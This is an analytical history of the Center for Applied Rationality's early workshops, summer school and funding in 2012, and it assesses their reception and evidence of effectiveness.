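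The post said that the Institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within a year. But by December 2012 it had sold its Summit conference to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that taught courses on new technology, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. The Institute had now given up both of its main public activities, first rationality training, which brought in less money, and then the Summit.

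Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a future "Friendly AI team", and the Institute could not use it for daily expenses. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in its operations since the first Summit in 2006. He wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In his view, it had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them.

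The Institute had already tried out the new way of working for a week in November, when Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues worked together on a single problem in Friendly AI. They mainly wanted to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They thought their results were worth between one and three papers. In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

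The newsletter called CFAR "now-separate" and announced that CFAR would soon hold its own fundraiser. The two organisations still drew on the same small circle of people. Michael Blume, one of the donors who put up matching funds for the Institute that winter, was CFAR's secretary in 2013. Jesse Liptrap, who had become the Institute's treasurer in December 2011, was CFAR's treasurer by 2014.

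## The three minicamps of summer 2012

The Singularity Institute offered its training for free in 2011 and began charging for it in 2012. On 29 March, Anna Salamon announced three minicamps in the San Francisco Bay Area: long weekends from 11 to 13 May and from 22 to 24 June, and an eight-day camp from 21 to 28 July. CFAR's staff later counted the May weekend as its first workshop, although the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the legal change of name to 10 July. The Institute was still renting the houses and retreat centres where participants slept.

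### Instructors, places and hours

The announcement, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, named six instructors: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Luke Muehlhauser and Michael Smith. All four of CFAR's founders were on the list. Yudkowsky, who had only visited the 2011 minicamp, was now supposed to teach. Each camp would take about two dozen people and cost $650 for a weekend or $1,500 for the week, with a few scholarships available.

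The application form took about ten minutes, and newcomers had to have read only fifteen posts from the Sequences. Salamon wanted a more varied group than the year before, including older people. She also urged people who doubted they would get in to apply, because many of the most valuable participants so far had hesitated to apply. The staff hoped to hire teachers and curriculum designers from among the participants.

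Each day would have five hours of core sessions, mostly exercises, split between morning and evening. That is about 15 hours for a weekend and 40 for the July camp, compared with the 48 hours planned in 2011. A lighter timetable made sense because participants in 2011 had complained of too much material and too little practice, but 15 hours is very little time to practise anything. Salamon admitted that nobody could learn rationality in three days, or even a week, but she thought it was long enough to "learn how to learn rationality".

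Much of the content was similar to that of the 2011 minicamp. Participants would make rough numerical estimates, apply Bayes' theorem to daily life, map their strengths and weaknesses as reasoners, and work on their clothes and body language. The largest change was in how the staff presented existential risk, which had been in the title of the 2011 minicamp and had taken up three of its sixteen sessions. In 2012 they dropped it from the title, and the announcement mentioned it only as a subject for optional individual meetings, although Salamon later recalled that the camps included a class or two on AI safety.

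### "Kind of is a standard workshop"

The announcement opened with a 2011 participant's recommendation: "if you're looking for superpowers, this is the place to start." One sympathetic reader, who expected to apply, wrote that they would not be comfortable showing the page to anybody outside LessWrong. The reader pointed out that an organisation that charges strangers for an intensive programme reminds people of things they have learned to avoid, from a "multilevel marketing seminar" to a "Christian retreat". The reader wanted a specific example of an exercise, a provisional schedule showing who would teach what, and a breakdown of costs to show that the camps were not a fundraiser for the Institute.

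An organiser gave the costs and described the session on the value of information. The full programme was harder to describe because the staff were still "in the middle of some agonizing about priorities", with the first camp at most six weeks away.

Another reader thought the announcement looked like a run-of-the-mill self-help scam, "complete with testimonials and everything". Someone replied that plenty of people pay for those, and that such people need help with their rationality. A third reader always looked for bad reviews before buying anything and, on finding none, assumed that the seller had planted the good ones. This reader's request for bad reviews led Salamon to publish the complaints from the 2011 exit survey.

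She accepted the comparison, writing that the minicamp "kind of is a standard workshop", like one on public speaking, Italian cooking or self-help. She said it differed in teaching Bayesian mathematics, microeconomics and the cognitive science of common errors, and in bringing together LessWrong readers who wanted to use these ideas. She wondered whether the testimonials and survey figures had misled people. She had meant only that people like her readers had enjoyed the camp, so her readers might too. She advised anyone who wanted proof that it would change their life to wait for a later year, though she was not sure the staff would ever have such proof.

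This was an honest answer, but better content does not make a workshop effective. A commenter explained that outsiders struggle to judge effectiveness because good advice is mixed in with the scams, and most self-help programmes cover the same basics because those fix the biggest problems. A sensible lesson on planning could therefore appear in an excellent course or a worthless one.

The religious comparison came up again when a reader asked for evidence "that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily". One 2011 participant listed his improvements, then conceded that someone back from such a retreat would give the same report in different words. The participant who had flown in from Europe instead compared the minicamp to an academic summer school, and thought the only real difference between either of them and a Christian camp was that what they taught was mostly correct. That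 difference is real for Bayes' theorem and the research on biases, but there was no comparable evidence that a week of exercises makes people better at using them.

Another 2011 participant addressed the worry that the camps led people to adopt the same beliefs. This person had watched for "cheering for the team" and seen none. Some people had come because of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and many were strongly sceptical about existential risk. However, more people were interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) than one would expect in a random group of thirty.

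Some of the advice was more practical, such as a reader's reply to an organiser who had asked how to fix the one-to-five feedback forms from the weekly sessions. The reader recommended the Net Promoter Score, which businesses use. Customers rate from zero to ten how likely they are to recommend a product, and the company subtracts the percentage who answer six or less from the percentage who answer nine or ten. If 12 of 20 participants gave a nine or ten, five gave a seven or eight, and three gave six or less, the score would be 60 − 15 = 45. People who give everything a seven count neither for nor against. The score still measures only whether people liked the camp.

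A professional in Seattle with little holiday left wrote that a long weekend there would be much more attractive, since only the instructors would have to travel. Others asked the staff to film the sessions. One argued that videos would not discourage people from coming, because the main benefit of a camp was meeting people.

### The Checklist of Rationality Habits

CFAR's *Checklist of Rationality Habits* (2012), which the staff updated that July, is the best guide to what they wanted participants to learn. Salamon posted it on LessWrong on 7 November 2012. She wrote in her introduction that the staff used it in the opening session of the minicamps, and that she had written it with Yudkowsky and several others.

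By July, the staff had changed their minds about what the checklist was for. In April, Alex Vermeer (2012), in *rating your curiosity (looking for feedback)*, asked an online LessWrong group to comment on a draft he was preparing for Salamon. He described it as a way to "measure" rationality and track progress, since people who could answer yes to more questions were probably doing better. In July, participants were told that the list was a personal "wish-list" of habits and that nobody would use it to judge how rational they were.

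The checklist has 24 habits in six groups. Fourteen are about noticing surprises, examining beliefs, and getting out of arguments that go in circles. The other ten are about inner conflicts, decisions, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants ticked a box to show when they had last used each habit: today or yesterday, in the last week, month or year, before that, or never.

The boxes would make a poor test because they record only successes. Someone who noticed one odd thing yesterday and overlooked fifty would tick the same box as someone who overlooked none, and people can't report what they failed to notice. This doesn't matter much for a wish-list, where "never" marks a habit worth trying.

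The first habit is noticing confusion. Suppose a man believes that his flight leaves on Thursday, but on Tuesday a travel company emails to tell him to prepare for his flight "tomorrow". He should stop at the small feeling that something is off, think "I notice that I am confused", and check his ticket, rather than dismiss the email as a badly timed automatic message. The example came from a LessWrong user who did not stop, and missed the plane. The check takes a minute, so it is worth making even if most such emails are mistakes.

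Another habit is to judge evidence by imagining a world in which a claim is true and one in which it is false, and asking where the evidence is more likely. The checklist's example is Amanda Knox, an American student whom Italian courts convicted of murder and later acquitted. By its account, she turned cartwheels in her cell after many hours of interrogation, and the prosecutor argued that she was celebrating. Someone with this habit would ask how often an innocent detainee would turn cartwheels and how often a guilty one would, rather than start by looking for an innocent explanation. If both would do it about equally often, the cartwheels are not evidence of guilt or innocence.

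Often the evidence favours one side only slightly, and people are tempted to ignore it. When another driver knocked off Salamon's side mirror, the accident was legally the other driver's fault, and probably actually their fault too. She decided she should still think a little less of her own driving, because such accidents happen more often to bad drivers.

Some invented figures show how much less. Suppose she thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she was a careless driver, and that 6 per cent of careless drivers lose a mirror this way in a year, compared with 4 per cent of careful ones. Her odds of being careless were 20 to 80. The accident is one and a half times as likely if she is careless, so the odds become 30 to 80, and the chance rises to about 27 per cent. She should not conclude from this that she is a careless driver. But if she dismisses each accident because it proves nothing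 by itself, she will miss the evidence that five of them provide together.

Other habits are for making decisions. Salamon's brother was wondering whether to leave Santa Barbara, where his college friends lived, and look for a better-paid programming job in Silicon Valley. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, so he reversed the question. If he already lived in Silicon Valley, would he take a $70,000 pay cut to move to Santa Barbara and be with his friends? He decided he would not. Reversing the question doesn't remove every bias, since it makes him focus on losing the money instead of losing his friends. But someone who would refuse to move in either direction learns that he mostly prefers to stay where he is.

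Yudkowsky's example involves sunk costs, which the staff had been writing drills about that winter. He had bought a $1,400 mattress online that he could not return, slept badly on it, and was reluctant to pay for another. He reminded himself that the $1,400 was gone whatever he did, and that better sleep would benefit him every night. Over five years, a second mattress at the same price would cost about 77 cents a night.

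The last group uses rewards to train habits, as psychologists do with pigeons. During three four-hour writing sessions, Yudkowsky got an M&M and a smile every time he said something nice to somebody. He reported that several people noticed he was still warmer months later. Salamon had realised that she pictured everything that could go wrong each time she sent an email, which punished her for sending it. She began smiling when she pressed "Send" instead, and found that she put off her email much less. Each story is about one person, and friends who knew about the M&Ms may have been looking for a change.

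Most of the examples come from the staff's own lives, and a few from the founding of CFAR itself. One habit is to settle an argument with an experiment. When the staff were arguing about what to call the organisation, Galef ended the dispute by testing names on about 120 people. Another habit is to look for a concrete prediction that two people disagree about. When somebody worried that rationality training might be "fake", Smith asked what results this person expected from the lessons that Smith did not.

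Ben Hoffman, a 2011 participant who blogs as Benquo, later suggested a way to understand how the curriculum had changed since he attended. He thought a teacher could teach behaviour that carries over to new situations by training a habit that produces other behaviour. For example, someone who takes out a map when they think "I don't know how to get there" can find a route they have never taken. A teacher could also supply a diagnostic tool, such as recognising frustration and then asking how to prevent the problem next time, not whom to blame. Many items on the checklist fit this description because they start from a feeling or thought that could come up anywhere.

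The checklist is still on the organisation's website as CFAR's *Rationality Checklist*, but Salamon has become less attached to this style of teaching. In *Comment reply*, written much later, she hoped to steer future workshops away from something close to self-help. She wanted participants to investigate or build things in the outside world rather than acquire "rationality habits" by fitting their minds to a ready-made plan. The readers who objected in 2012 had worried mainly about appearances, but she came to share some of their unease about the teaching itself.

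### What participants made of it

A nursing student who attended in May wrote the fullest account of the 2012 camps. She posted it on LessWrong a year later, after volunteering at CFAR's May 2013 workshop. She was an outsider only in that CFAR did not employ her, but her account is unusually specific about what had and hadn't worked.

She arrived tired and left "twice as exhausted, with teetering piles of ideas" and little time or energy to use them. She also left with a list of thirteen goals for the year, which she had never bothered to make before. By the following May she had achieved four, partly achieved five, and failed at the other four. Her account is more informative than most testimonials because few participants at any of the camps reported their failures as well as their successes. But it isn't evidence of how many of the nine goals she would have achieved, even partly, if someone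 had just told her to write a list.

When asked whether the camp had been worth the money, she replied that she had paid about $1,000 including travel. She had become more confident and more willing to try new things, so she had taken a part-time hospital job that scared her and had earned well over $1,000 from it. She had also started to consider salaries when comparing jobs, which had previously seemed somehow immoral to her. But she wrote that her final placement in intensive care could have gone much better if she had opened her workshop notes and applied them. Instead, she had floundered and tried things at random. She had the techniques written down but did not think of them under pressure, a problem that the drills and the checklist were supposed to solve.

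Most of what she disliked came from how hard the weekend was for an introvert. Even a year later, when she was a volunteer and could skip classes, she had to miss conversations she wanted to have to get time alone. The 2012 weekend was also chaotic, and the instructors presented material far faster than people could absorb it. Some participants found Rejection Therapy, carried over from the Boot Camp, quite awful, though she did not. People at the camp seemed to admire personal productivity systems, but nobody taught much about how to set one up. A year later, the list for the group's Skype calls had shrunk by three-quarters, to six people.

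By May 2013, she wrote, classes started and finished on time, the lessons built on one another, and a gentler exercise had replaced Rejection Therapy. CFAR also stayed in touch with participants for six weeks afterwards. She thought the first workshop had been "awesome" and the later one about ten times better. A commenter who had attended the May 2012 camp and a March 2013 workshop agreed that punctual classes had made a big difference.

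CFAR (2013) republished parts of her account on its website. The extracts include her wish that the first camp had been longer and less chaotic, and her enthusiasm for both workshops. They leave out the tally of goals and her complaints about the pace and the lack of quiet, which makes them much less useful as a review than the full account on LessWrong.

Another person who attended in May 2012 remembered coming to meet people from the internet and believing that "it's almost all selection effects", meaning that CFAR's participants would be impressive because impressive people applied. Years later, this person thought CFAR had produced or popularised a handful of techniques that seemed real, which was more than they had expected. The suspicion about selection was reasonable, and the staff had by then found a way to test it.

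### Admission by lot

The staff had planned to try choosing participants at random for later events if the 2011 minicamp went well, and in the summer of 2012 they did so for some of the applicants. Fifteen people were admitted, and 17 who were not became the control group.

Random selection was a great improvement on the 2011 comparison group, which consisted of people the staff had passed over for others. When chance decides who gets in, those admitted should be no more talented or ambitious on average than those who aren't, except by luck. This was the first time the Institute or CFAR had run the kind of experiment Yudkowsky had called for in 2009. Most participants were not part of it, since the three camps had about two dozen places each, or roughly 70 in total.

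Both groups filled in an online survey before the camps and another about a year later, and the staff also asked friends of people in both groups to fill in surveys about them. The staff also surveyed the other participants and a comparison group of LessWrong readers, neither of which was randomly assigned. Before the camps, the staff interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored the answers for epistemic rationality. The scores proved unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so the staff didn't repeat the interviews afterwards. As a result, the trial had no before-and-after comparison on the measure closest to what CFAR was trying to teach.

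In a short summary in December 2013, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved after a year. Emotional stability and people's confidence that they could solve their own problems had improved, but many more results showed no effect. The staff called the findings on income, happiness and exercise "non-negligible evidence of absence", but acknowledged that the study was too small to detect anything but very large effects.

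With 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation. If incomes had a standard deviation of $40,000, the camp would have had to raise the average by about $40,000 a year for the test to have that chance. The test would have detected a gain of half a standard deviation, which would be excellent for a few days' training, only a little more than one time in four. Even if the two groups had ended up with the same average income, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a $29,000 loss to a $29,000 gain. The result is evidence against the superpowers in the advertisement, but it is little evidence for or against modest benefits.

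The positive findings also need caution, because the staff had asked so many questions that a few results were likely to look significant by chance. An organiser explained that they had launched the study expecting most results to be negative and some of the positive ones to be flukes, and wanted to find out which ideas deserved a more careful test.

One reader was disappointed that CFAR had reported the negative results apparently without reacting to them, and asked whether any evidence could persuade it to close. The reader would have expected the camps to at least increase exercise, which seemed easy and just the sort of thing CFAR was trying to do. A past participant replied that a year was too short for income to change much, that happiness was hard to shift, and that a motivational weekend was unlikely to change how much people exercised. Someone else asked why CFAR had measured three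 things it did not expect to improve. The organiser said that the staff would keep revising their lessons, based mostly on their own impressions but also on formal tests, and that they did not want to run trials as a ritual to please donors.

CFAR promised to publish the details soon, but had not done so when it released a larger study about two years later. A member of the control group complained that this made the new data harder to trust. A staff member replied that the team had thought the 2012 results too uninformative to write up, and added, "In retrospect, that decision was a mistake."

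The larger study, CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, followed 135 people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. They too reported greater emotional stability and confidence a year later, which makes it somewhat less likely that the 2012 gains were flukes. They were also happier, but their incomes had not changed significantly. The study had no control group, because CFAR thought it too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. CFAR had done this with 17 people in 2012, and one of them commented on the new study that they had still never been to a workshop and would be happy to answer another survey.

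## A summer school and an entrepreneurs' workshop, August to November 2012

Most people who came to the early camps had found them through LessWrong. In August 2012 CFAR began looking elsewhere, first among high school students who did well in mathematics competitions and then among people who ran companies. Andrew Critch had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. His *Rationality as a social movement* describes a weekly seminar on mathematics, productivity, happiness and decision-making that he and Nisan Stiennon, from Stanford, ran in Berkeley's mathematics department that spring. He says it was very well attended. Eliezer Yudkowsky probably saw the Bayes game with the phone and the pen at the seminar.

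### A camp for olympiad students

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) ran at UC Berkeley from 6 to 13 August 2012. The Singularity Institute had proposed the idea in its 2011 strategic plan, before CFAR had its name. The plan described a two-week summer programme for young people who had qualified for the training programmes of the US mathematics or computing olympiads, or who had shown similar talent, such as by placing in the top 50 of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. They would learn about decision theory and anthropics (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), then try some research. The Institute hoped for useful results and perhaps a recruit. It meant to run the programme only if its fundraising grew by $500,000, about as much as it had been spending in a year.

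SPARC kept the plan's audience but dropped most of its syllabus. It lasted eight days and took only high school students. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser put the cost at roughly $30,000 and said there would be no classes on existential risk. But he expected the camp to draw young people towards "efficient altruism in general", meaning the use of evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He told a reader who asked about undergraduates that a version for them was in planning, if the Institute could raise the money.

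Several of the Institute's staff developed the camp with Paul Christiano, a research associate there who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Institute and CFAR both sponsored it. Critch writes of the 2012 camp as something "we" did, so he probably taught there too. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) gives two reasons for the Institute's involvement: SPARC was related to the launch of CFAR, and it would help to find "elite young math talent that may be useful in our research efforts".

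### Choosing the students

On 20 April the blog of Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics, announced a free camp on maths and rationality. The announcement, quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, invited students ranging from those about to start high school to those who had just graduated. The organisers also posted invitations to students they wanted, and these alone brought in as many of the strongest candidates as they could handle.

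Contest results counted heavily in the screening. In June, LessWrong readers debated whether contests were a good measure of ability in the discussion *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure*. One reader, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad, said that contests miss talented people who never hear of them, are busy with something else, or put off entering, and that good teachers and enthusiastic parents can help produce a medal. The reader also saw no sign of altruism in contest success, since two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Another reader had won an IMO gold medal some twenty years earlier and had hardly used his mathematics since university.

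An organiser, evidently Christiano, agreed that contests overlook most students of similar ability, and described himself as "a very marginal IMO medalist" who would have missed out in most nearby possible worlds. He defended contests because they produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign of talent available before people start doing research. His other reason was that contest students form a community that SPARC's instructors understood and had credibility with, and that he thought could benefit from learning about rationality.

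Both sides could be right. Suppose that 1,000 high school students have the ability SPARC was looking for, and that 60 students reach the olympiad training programme, of whom 50 have it. If the organisers invite those 60, five in six of the invited students will be suitable, but the organisers will miss 950 others who are. That hardly matters for filling a small camp, but it matters much more if the Institute also wants to find the best future researchers, because it will never meet 95 per cent of the candidates.

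Readers of Muehlhauser's post asked whether the camp was needed. Summer programmes such as Ross and PROMYS already taught mathematics to gifted teenagers, with experienced teachers and far more money, and one reader thought the Institute could approach their students a few years later. Muehlhauser replied that those programmes did not teach what SPARC would teach, and did not put the students "into contact with us". Another reader found that three of seven competing programmes ran until 11 August, five days after SPARC began, and suggested starting a week later to avoid the clash. The other programmes might then be happy to advertise SPARC, the reader added. The organisers still began the following year's camp on 5 August.

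### What the students learned

Christiano described the content as a "roughly even mix of LessWrong-style rationality and technical foundations for probabilistic reasoning". Critch's *sparc 2013 curriculum development workshop* lists three aims that the teachers had in 2012 and expected to keep. The first was to give students mathematical tools for thinking about world-scale decisions, such as basic machine learning and ways to compare public policies or charities. The second was to have them practise noticing common biases, for example when choosing a career or project. The third was to improve their work habits and social skills, including talking to strangers, so that they could join teams working on important problems.

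Choosing between charities shows why such students might need both halves of the mix. Suppose one charity can save a life for $5,000. Another wants $1 million for a campaign with a 1 in 50 chance of changing a law, which would save 20,000 lives. The campaign would save 400 lives on average, at $2,500 each, so it looks twice as good. An olympiad student can do this sum instantly. But if the chance of success is really 1 in 500, the campaign costs $25,000 per life, five times as much as the first charity. The answer depends on a guess about politics, and contest problems give no practice at making such guesses or at noticing when one wants the guess to be high.

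In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Christiano told supporters that SPARC "drew many of the very best high school mathematicians" and that they were enthusiastic. He thought it had been received about as well as CFAR's other programmes. He hoped this would make it easier to run more camps, teach CFAR how to reach a wider audience, and earn it a good reputation. Critch expected to change much of the curriculum but keep the three aims "because the students really seemed to like it".

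The staff again judged a camp by how much people enjoyed it. This makes somewhat more sense for SPARC than for the minicamps, because the organisers wanted a good reputation among students who enter contests, and students who enjoy a camp tell their friends.

A separate problem is that the students were teenagers, and the Institute hoped that some of them would eventually work for it. It said so mainly on its own website and on LessWrong, where few of their parents were likely to look. Leaving out existential risk did mean that nobody was lecturing the students on the sponsor's cause.

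SPARC was one of the longest-lasting projects from CFAR's first year. Christiano's slides, *SPARC* (2017), describe a 12-day camp with 30 students and 30 hours of class. By then he assumed that the students were very good at quantitative thinking, and saw the camp's purpose as getting them to think as rigorously about many other subjects, perhaps several years earlier than they otherwise would. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $560,000 over two years, partly in the hope that students would learn about effective altruism. Muehlhauser had hoped for much the same thing in 2012.

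### Why entrepreneurs?

CFAR held "Rationality for Entrepreneurs" in the Bay Area from 16 to 18 November. It wanted ambitious, fairly successful people who liked analytic thinking and cared about practical projects, whether or not they had read LessWrong. Despite the title, CFAR also expected programmers, managers and people from finance. Some participants' companies would pay the $3,900 fee.

Anna Salamon explained the choice when she advertised the next workshops. She called entrepreneurs "picky" and "articulate" and said they already had practical skills in business and productivity that CFAR could combine with its own material. She thought CFAR would develop a better art of rationality through contact with many kinds of capable people than with LessWrong readers alone.

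This is a good argument for using entrepreneurs as critics. Someone who makes dozens of decisions a week is likely to say so if a lesson on making decisions is useless to them. It is a weaker argument for judging the lessons by how the participants' companies do, because luck plays a large part in whether a young company survives.

### Old lessons, new examples

Much of the material came from the minicamps, with examples from business. The lesson on sunk costs was now about changing a company's direction, dropping a bad hire, or admitting that a cofounder had been right. Exercises in social courage prepared people to ask investors for $10 million. In the session on the value of information, participants would look for $20 experiments that might return $2,000. Such an experiment is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1 per cent, even if it "probably won't work".

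A session on taking advice drew on theorems about disagreement. Under ideal conditions, people who reason perfectly from the same starting assumptions cannot predict which way they will disagree. Suppose a founder thinks a deal has an 80 per cent chance of closing, but expects her partner to give a lower figure even after hearing hers. If she trusts his judgement as much as her own, the doubt she expects from him is already evidence, so she should lower her figure before he speaks. Participants would then play a game, similar to the Boot Camp's updating game, that showed whether they gave other people's opinions too much or too little weight.

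The format had changed more than the content. CFAR promised that after the opening session no instructor would speak for more than five minutes at a time. Participants would work in groups of six, with one instructor for every three participants, so instructors would repeat each session several times a day. CFAR kept the nights free because earlier participants had valued the late-night conversations, and it offered six weeks of help afterwards. These changes addressed the old complaint about too much lecturing but did less about the complaint of too much material, because the timetable still fitted about twenty sessions into three days.

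Four of the sessions went to guest speakers. Daniel Reeves talked about Beeminder, the goal-tracking service he had co-founded. Yan Zhang, a mathematician who taught at SPARC the following year, spoke on redesigning one's life with ideas from games and psychology. Liron Shapira, who ran the startup Quixey and had become an adviser to the Institute in April, spoke on self-presentation. Geoff Anders of Leverage Research was to teach the techniques his organisation had used to keep up 75 hours of productive work per person per week. One LessWrong reader looked for more about this claim on the organisation's website and found nothing.

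AI and existential risk did not appear on the timetable. One LessWrong reader was glad, because those subjects tend to polarise people.

### The reception online

On LessWrong, past participants recommended the workshop warmly. A freelance writer who had been to the July camp said she now finished blog posts in about half the time. She thought the camp's advantage over other sources of similar advice was that it taught people to notice when a skill would help. A June participant was less sure. He thought the lessons had improved a good deal since then, and singled out a new one on staying calm under stress. But he had disliked the June version of an exercise in approaching strangers, and did not see how CFAR could guarantee that a group with very different levels of shyness would find it entertaining.

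Another reader asked for evidence that participants would be "surrounded by other ambitious, successful, practically-minded folks", and was told that this simply described how CFAR selected people. A 2011 participant added that the new price would select for people who were serious about improving themselves and had money. One reader could afford to come but could not get time off work at such short notice.

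The angriest argument was about whether the workshop announcement belonged on LessWrong. One reader called it spam because it advertised a paid service on a discussion forum. Others pointed out that CFAR had grown out of LessWrong and that CFAR's logo was on the site's banner. The critic kept posting in ways that avoided the site's penalty for replying to unpopular comments, and a moderator began deleting his posts. Another reader thought the critic was wrong but objected that the deletions made it look as though LessWrong silenced dissenters.

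Programmers and startup founders discussed the workshop on Hacker News, a technology forum, nine days before it began. The thread, kf's *Rationality for Entrepreneurs* (2012), received 78 points and 17 comments. One man who had attended the July camp said that Salamon's class on fungibility had prompted him to change the direction of one of his businesses. CFAR was hoping for this sort of result, but he did not say whether the change had helped the business.

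Much of the thread's enthusiasm came from people already connected to CFAR. Four commenters had attended its camps, and two others admired Anders. The newcomers were more guarded. One wrote that the schedule "reads like a table of contents from a self-help book", then added that this could be a good thing. He was surprised that young men with endless free learning materials online were so keen on lifestyle instruction. Another could not afford the fee. CFAR's president encouraged a third, who was working at a startup before college, to apply for a scholarship. Somebody else asked for a version on the east coast.

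### Two bets on talent

The two programmes selected people in nearly opposite ways. SPARC's organisers looked for measured ability, wrote to the students they wanted and charged nothing. The November participants put themselves forward, and most had to pay or find an employer who would. The organisers also expected results on very different timescales. One LessWrong commenter estimated that olympiad students would need another five to ten years of study before they could do basic research. Entrepreneurs could try a technique at work straight away and report problems during the six weeks of follow-up.

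Both groups consisted of unusually capable people who were comfortable with numbers. A lesson that works on them may fail with everybody else, so neither group tested whether CFAR could raise the sanity waterline. But CFAR had already chosen to concentrate on people who were easy to teach, and early in 2013 an organiser wrote that the workshops most helped those who had done the most to improve their own lives beforehand.

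Salamon thought the participants in the November workshop had brought better social skills and more practical advice than earlier groups, so CFAR aimed for the same mix at its next two workshops, in January and March 2013, and put off camps meant only for LessWrong readers until the summer. One person had left the November workshop because he expected "an organized operation with suits", and Salamon now warned applicants who cared about professional polish to stay away. She also warned off anyone who wanted only scientifically tested methods, since much of the curriculum was still "informed guesswork".

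## Prices and funding in the first year

The three-day workshop in November 2012 cost $3,900 at full price. Six months earlier the Singularity Institute had charged $650 for a camp of the same length, and a year before that it had charged nothing.

| Programme | Length | Full price | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minicamp and Boot Camp, summer 2011 | 8 days; about ten weeks | Free | – |
| Minicamps, May and June 2012 | 3 days | $650 | $217 |
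| Minicamp, July 2012 | 8 days | $1,500 | $188 |
| Entrepreneurs' workshop, November 2012 | 3 days | $3,900 | $1,300 |
| Workshops, April to July 2013 | 4 days | $3,900 | $975 |

The organisers warned in March 2012 that prices would probably go up in later years, and prices rose sixfold before the end of 2012.

By the spring of 2013, according to Julia Galef's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* (2013), the fee covered three days of classes in groups of four to six, a fourth day to practise and make plans, food and lodging at a retreat centre near San Francisco, six weeks of individual follow-up, and a place in the alumni network. Participants who skipped the fourth day paid $3,400. CFAR's tax return for 2013 mentions six one-hour phone sessions for each participant as follow-up. For a workshop of twenty people, that is 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for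 one instructor.

Even so, an hour of class had become much more expensive. The May 2012 camp cost $650 for about 15 hours, or $43 an hour. Three days in 2013 cost $3,400 for 18 hours, or $189 an hour.

### Scholarships and discounts

CFAR offered some financial aid at every stage. In 2012 it had a few scholarships, and the staff urged people who couldn't afford a camp to apply anyway. One reader asked about saving money by sleeping in a hostel and living on groceries. Another calculated that the camp and flight would cost two months' salary, but thought a hostel would be unwise after sleeping badly in one before. An organiser guessed that commuters would pay about half price, since they would still eat with everyone else.

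The November workshop offered partial scholarships. In 2013 Galef wrote that aid was available to many people who thought they wouldn't qualify, and the staff had more aid for April than for May or July. One past participant and his girlfriend both received scholarships, and their biggest expense was travel to the United States.

By the end of 2013 CFAR was giving particular weight to an applicant's wish to do good when it awarded scholarships. Staff informally called these awards "altruism scholarships". Recipients included people from the Institute (by then MIRI) and from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, as well as students with no connection to any such group.

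### What a camp cost to run

The organisers gave readers of *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* enough figures to estimate roughly whether the 2012 camps made money. Lodging and meals started at about $90 per person per night, and the latest quotes were nearer $115. A three-day camp required four nights. About five full-time staff worked for more than a month before each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month.

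| | Three-day camp | Eight-day camp |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from 25 people | $16,250 | $37,500 |
| Lodging and meals | $9,000 to $11,500 | $20,250 to $25,875 |
| Five staff for one month | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Result | Loss of $7,750 to $10,250 | Between a $2,250 gain and a $3,375 loss |

These calculations assume that all 25 participants paid in full, that the eight-day camp needed nine nights, and that the staff worked for exactly one month. They leave out the staff's own beds and meals, payroll taxes and supplies. The break-even price of a weekend would then have been between $960 and $1,060. The longer camp came much closer to breaking even because it needed about the same month of preparation and brought in more than twice as much.

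The real losses were probably larger. In December 2013 CFAR told donors that fees from its pilot minicamps hadn't even covered room and board, let alone staff time. The weekend fees in the table exceed room and board by at least $4,750, but instructors' lodging and scholarships could have used up that margin. If six instructors stayed with the 25 participants for four nights at $115 per person per night, room and board would come to $14,260. Covering that would take 22 full fees, so four full scholarships would leave the camp short. CFAR may also have been counting the free minicamp of 2011.

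### The staff's contribution

Low salaries kept these losses down. In January 2012 the staff advertised for people to write katas, offering $36,000 a year. A LessWrong reader objected that schoolteachers with some of the same skills earned much more, and suspected the Institute of looking for true believers or exploiting young people who didn't know what they were worth. The reader thought the advertisement should at least have explained what applicants would be giving up.

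Anna Salamon replied that the project needed help immediately and had little money. She and several colleagues already worked for such pay, and she said she lived comfortably on it. If the new organisation did well, it might be able to pay market wages within a year or two. She denied that the salary was a "sneaky attempt to obtain only dedicated idealists". Another reader said that unemployment was around 9 per cent and that he would gladly fight for the job if his plans to train as a doctor fell through.

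The critic put the median pay of full-time American workers with a bachelor's degree at $56,000. If the five people who prepared each camp could have earned that elsewhere, they were together giving up $100,000 a year, more than CFAR's recorded income for 2012. Paying each of them $56,000 would have added about $8,300 to the cost of each camp and roughly doubled its loss.

### Who paid the difference

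Since CFAR itself spent almost nothing in 2012, the losses fell mainly on the Institute and the people who gave to it.

Donors to the Institute's July 2012 matching drive could earmark their gifts for the training. With the match, a $100 gift brought CFAR $200. It is unclear how much donors earmarked.

That winter the two charities raised money separately. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) offered to match up to $115,000 in donations made by 5 January 2013, to help fund the Institute's research. Guy Srinivasan, who had attended the 2011 minicamp, was one of the eight people who put up the matching money, according to the Singularity Institute's newsletter. Luke Muehlhauser had said that the minicamp paid for itself through later donations. Srinivasan's gift is the kind he had in mind, though Srinivasan might have given the money anyway.

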